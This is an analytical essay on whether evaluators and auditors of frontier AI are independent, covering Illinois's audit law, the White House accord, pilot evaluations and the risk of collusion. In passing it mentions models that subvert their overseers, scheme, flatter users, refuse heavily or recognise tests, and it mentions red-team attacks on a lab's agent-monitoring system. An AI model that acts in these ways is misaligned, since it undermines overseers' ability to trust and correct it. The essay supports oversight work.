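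Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes Apollo's part in the pilot. Six of its staff will work at OpenAI for four months to examine whether training rewards a model for subverting its overseers, whether tests can elicit this behaviour, whether it happens when OpenAI uses models internally, and whether anyone could detect the reasoning behind it. OpenAI agreed to let Apollo publicly explain the conditions and limits of its work.

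Apollo soon used that right. EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reported on 4 December that, according to Apollo, OpenAI had narrowed the pilot, which might leave Apollo unable to reach a definite finding. An evaluator too friendly with the company it was evaluating would have little reason to say so in public. The limits Apollo described also mean that a report of no problems from this pilot would be weak evidence that none existed.

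### What the rules require

Illinois has the strictest law. Governor JB Pritzker signed it on 6 July 2026 (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026, *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*), and it takes effect in January 2027. From January 2028 it requires an annual independent audit of any developer that has trained a model using more than a set amount of computing power and has annual revenue over $500 million. The state's attorney general can seek penalties of up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for each later one.

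The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* leaves the developer to choose and pay the auditor, within limits:

- Neither side may have a financial interest in the other.
- Neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the audit's results.
- The auditor must be competent, which includes having access to people with technical expertise in AI safety.
- The auditor's report must name the people who worked on it and disclose their conflicts of interest.

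The auditor sees unredacted documents. The developer has 30 days to publish the report. It may first remove trade secrets and details that would endanger security, as long as it describes what it removed and why. State officials also receive a redacted copy.

Under this law, the auditor checks whether the developer published a safety framework, followed it and met the law's related duties. A developer with a weak framework could pass by following it, so a clean audit will show less than it may seem to.

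The law bans result-based pay but doesn't limit how often a developer may switch auditors, so a developer can still penalize a critical report by hiring someone else the following year. If AI developers switched as readily as American accounting firms did (69% of the time after a bad opinion and 32% after a better one), and an audit earned $2 million a year, a critical report would cost the auditor an expected (0.69 − 0.32) × $2 million = $740,000 in next year's fees.

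Six companies signed the voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence (the Trump administration's term for AI) on 29 September 2026. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes its four layers: controls on the models, an internal team that checks the controls, an external auditor or evaluator who assesses whether the controls work, and an independent board committee that receives the reports.

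The companies have since agreed to hire their auditors by 31 December 2026, according to *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* (Stan, 2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing. The companies' minimum standards for their controls aren't due until 31 January 2027, so the auditors may start work before they have any standards to audit against.

Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, objects that the accord doesn't define who qualifies as an assessor, what independence means or how to handle conflicts of interest. A firm could help design a company's controls and then give a favourable opinion on them. Desai's company sells accredited assessments and would gain from stricter qualifications, but the accord does lack these definitions.

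The AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition of evaluators, has published a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum conditions for independence, access and transparency in third-party evaluations. Evaluators can cite it when a developer offers poor terms, but the developer can still look for a less demanding evaluator.

| Arrangement | Who picks the evaluator | Who pays | What the developer can hold back |
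| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic and METR | Anthropic | METR takes no money from the labs | Narrow redactions |
| OpenAI's pilots | OpenAI | METR and Transluce take no money from OpenAI | Confidential information, and it can ask for delays |
| White House Accord | Each company | Each company | The accord sets no rule |
| Illinois law | Each developer | Each developer, whatever the result | Trade secrets and security details, with reasons |

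None of these arrangements creates a body to inspect the evaluators, as the PCAOB does for American auditors of public companies.

### Marriages, job moves and a shared movement

Many people who evaluate frontier AI know or have worked with the people who build it. Curi (2026) reported in the Axios article *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* that some White House officials and AI executives thought the existing evaluators were too close to the leading companies. METR had investigated an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, a site that hosts AI models. One of the lead outside investigators is married to Paul Christiano, whose reputation protocol needed no trusted seeds, and who had recently joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit foundation. An Anthropic employee had also left to work at METR. Critics also pointed to evaluators' links with effective altruism, a movement that tries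 to work out how to do the most good and has long worried about AI risk.

METR replied that it takes no funding from frontier labs and that Christiano joined the board after the investigation ended. AI companies and safety officials said that the research community has always been small and that people from the labs are well suited to judge what models can do.

The reply about timing is a good answer for that investigation, unless the parties already expected the appointment. It doesn't settle what should happen the next time METR examines OpenAI, when the investigator could step aside. The reply about funding rules out fees but not other benefits, such as access and future jobs. Someone who has left a lab may feel loyal to it or still own shares in it, whereas someone who hopes to be hired by a lab has a reason to please it now.

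The two accusations also imply opposite biases. If evaluators are too friendly with the companies, their reports would be too kind, and if they belong to a movement that fears AI, their reports would be too harsh. A reader would want to know about either bias, but a shared outlook is benign affinity and involves no trade.

Other ties come from research and investment. Apollo worked with OpenAI on several studies before its pilot, including tests of OpenAI's training against scheming. Journals such as PLOS ONE expect editors to disclose such recent collaborations and may replace those who have them. Anthropic took part in Goodfire's 2025 funding round. If Anthropic still has a stake, the Illinois law would bar Goodfire from auditing Anthropic but not its rival OpenAI.

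Nobody has publicly documented a case in which an evaluator of frontier AI traded a favourable finding for money, access or a finding in return. Some published work has been unwelcome to the developer. For example, a member of METR's staff spent three weeks attacking part of Anthropic's internal system for monitoring AI agents and found several new weaknesses. This proves little about the field as a whole, because there are few evaluations and much of the evidence is confidential.

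### The US government's own testers

A government institute doesn't depend on fees, but it may face pressure from its superiors. In November 2026, officials at the US Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI) had recently been asked to report informally to a White House office, according to two former officials quoted anonymously in ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story. Critics feared that the White House could alter or suppress findings to please the technology industry. Others thought that being closer to the president might bring the centre more influence and money.

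The centre's allocation is $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget. It had no permanent leader and had stopped publishing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and in August Congress began asking why.

Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026) relays a report by the news site The Information that three senior officials from the agency would move to the White House. They would work under Michael Kratsios, who directs the White House science office, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director. Kratsios also attended the meeting at which the companies agreed to their deadlines under the accord. If the report is right, someone involved in the administration's dealings with the companies would also supervise the people who test their models.

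Both accounts rest on unnamed sources, and neither describes anyone changing a finding. The halt in publication is the more serious problem for outsiders, because they can judge whether a reporting line has biased a report only if they can read it.

### Developers testing each other

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their in-house safety tests on each other's models, and they published the results in parallel that August. This is the closest example of reciprocal vouching in frontier AI, and the two companies formed the two-cycle openly and by agreement.

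Anthropic tested four OpenAI models. It judged that the reasoning models o3 and o4-mini behaved as well as its own models or better, but that GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 more readily helped simulated users do harm. All the models from both companies except o3 tended to flatter users to some degree.

OpenAI tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. It found that they were good at following a developer's instructions when a user's message conflicted with those instructions, but were easier than o3 and o4-mini to trick into breaking their safety rules. On questions that test whether a model makes up facts, the Claude models declined to answer up to 70% of the time. OpenAI's reasoning models refused less often and got more answers wrong.

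Each company therefore published criticism of the other and of its own models, which companies trading praise would not do. The tested models were already on sale, so outsiders could repeat many of the tests, although the two companies had relaxed some safeguards for each other. Publishing in parallel worked somewhat like simultaneous reveal, because neither company could read the other's published report before writing its own. Either could still have softened its criticism in the hope that the other would do the same.

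The exercise was voluntary and covered released models, so little depended on the results. In September 2026 Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX makes AI models, suggested that American and Chinese labs could review each other's models. Curi notes that some people doubt this will happen because the labs compete so fiercely. If mutual reviews decided whether a lab could release a model, the labs could gain much more by trading favorable reviews.

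By Xing and Brian's reasoning, a handful of labs that reviewed each other every year could keep trading favourable reviews, because with fixed pairings no lottery would hide a broken promise. Rivalry might stop the labs from cooperating, but it could also lead them to mark each other down, as neighbouring accounting firms may have done.

An AAAI-style ban on two-cycles, in which two parties review each other, would not prevent circular reviewing among labs. Suppose six labs each review one other lab and are each reviewed by one other lab. Because there are only six labs and each receives exactly one review, following the reviews from any lab eventually leads back to it. Every lab is therefore in a circle, whatever the assignment, and banning mutual pairs only means that each circle has at least three members. More reviews per lab would create more circles, so the only way to remove them is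 to bring in reviewers who have no models of their own under review.

Assigning reviewers to labs at random, and keeping the assignments secret until all the reports are published, would make collusion harder because a lab would not know whom to bargain with. Secrecy would be hard to keep, though, because a reviewer needs access to the model and the lab would see who was asking for it.

### Too few reports to search for patterns

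Researchers in other fields had far more data. Hilary and Lennox, for example, studied 1,001 peer reviews of accounting firms. If the Illinois law covered ten developers, it would produce ten audit reports a year, and collecting a sample of that size would take about a century.

Searching for a dense subgraph would not help detect collusion, because the whole network is dense. If each developer picked two evaluators at random from a field of six, any two developers would share at least one evaluator 60% of the time. METR has worked with four leading developers in a single exercise.

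Counting favourable verdicts does little better. If honest evaluators gave a favourable verdict 80% of the time, an evaluator would have to give 14 in a row before the probability of an honest evaluator doing the same fell below the usual 5% threshold. At two reports a year on the same developer, that would take seven years, and both the models and the staff would have changed several times. The 80% is also invented. Building a real null model would require knowing how safe the models were, which is what the evaluators are supposed to find out.

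Someone could check whether developers with clean audits had fewer safety incidents, as researchers did with accounting firms and malpractice claims. The Illinois law requires developers to report critical safety incidents to the state within 72 hours. But it exempts those reports from freedom-of-information requests and requires the state's annual summary to be anonymised, so only state officials could link an incident to the auditor who had approved the developer. Serious incidents should also be rare, so even the officials might have to wait years for enough cases.

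Documents are more useful than statistics for detecting collusive vouching by outside evaluators. METR published two versions of its Anthropic review, so readers can see what changed. Transluce plans to publish which of its requests OpenAI declined, which would be similarly useful. If an evaluator's criticisms regularly disappeared after the developer saw a draft, an investigator would have good reason to ask why, though the developer might only have been correcting factual errors.

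### Designs that don't wait for proof

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) makes the most detailed proposals. It recommends that auditors disclose their financial relationships and observe cooling-off periods when staff move between industry and audit work. It also recommends standard terms of engagement, so that companies cannot shop for a favourable auditor, and new ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they examine.

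The author list shows how small the field is. Six of the 48 are from METR, Apollo or Transluce, all of which OpenAI has since admitted as assessors. The paper notes that authorship doesn't imply endorsement of every claim. Evaluators know best where the current terms fail, but they are also proposing rules for their own field.

**Conflict registers and cooling-off periods.** The Illinois law already requires each audit report to disclose the audit staff's conflicts of interest, and OpenAI's pilot protocols include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods. A public register would collect such disclosures in one place and could also list past employers, shareholdings, close relatives at a lab and joint research. Readers could then give a report less weight because of its evaluators' ties, without accusing anyone of wrongdoing.

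In a small field, strict exclusions can leave a developer with too few eligible evaluators. If there were eight qualified evaluators, each with an independent 50% chance of a disqualifying tie to a given developer, the developer would be left with one evaluator or none about 4% of the time. If the chance of a tie were 75%, this would rise to 37%. Long cooling-off periods also exclude expertise, because the people with the most relevant experience have often worked at a lab recently.

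Developers could pay into a common fund that chose and paid the evaluators, much as in the Gujarat experiment. An evaluator would then lose no future fees by writing a critical report. The fund could also pay a bonus for accuracy, whereas a developer that paid one directly might break the Illinois rule against tying pay to results. But if the fund's board were made up of the companies that pay into it, evaluators would again depend on the companies they evaluate for their fees. Each developer would also still decide what an evaluator could see, unless a law or contract settled that in advance.

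Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which indicate how much confidence an audit deserves. At the lower levels, auditors rely heavily on what the company tells them. The first level matches the best current practice. The second requires more non-public information and covers the company as a whole, and they recommend it soon for the leading developers. At the fourth, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but the third and fourth levels aren't yet feasible.

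These levels would stop a narrow test from passing as a full audit, a confusion that also worries Desai, but they don't measure the auditor's honesty. An auditor with complete access could still write a positive report in return for a favour, and the high level printed on the report would make it more persuasive.

Brundage and colleagues propose a nonprofit to oversee auditors, modelled on the US Public Company Accounting Oversight Board. It could withdraw an auditor's accreditation, and the government would have final approval of its standards. Judging by how clients of American accounting firms responded, it should publish an overall grade as well as a list of faults.

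**Repeated tests by a second evaluator.** A second evaluator could repeat some AI tests, as the colleges did with pollution readings in Gujarat. Suppose an evaluator reports that a model gives dangerous help in 2% of attempts when the true rate is 8%. A second evaluator makes 200 attempts of the same kind and questions the report if ten or more succeed. That would catch the false report about 96% of the time and wrongly question an accurate one less than 1% of the time. One repeated test can reveal more than a search for patterns in years of verdicts, because it compares two measurements of the same thing.

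A mismatch between the two teams' results would not prove collusion. The second team might write better prompts, or the developer might have updated the model between tests, so the developer would have to keep an exact copy of the version the first team tested. The model might also recognise that it is being tested in one evaluation and not the other. Repetition works least well for the questions embedded evaluators were brought in to answer, such as whether training rewarded a model for deceiving its overseers or whether staff took a warning seriously. For those, if the developer gave both of them access, two evaluators could examine the same records separately and write their conclusions before seeing each other's.
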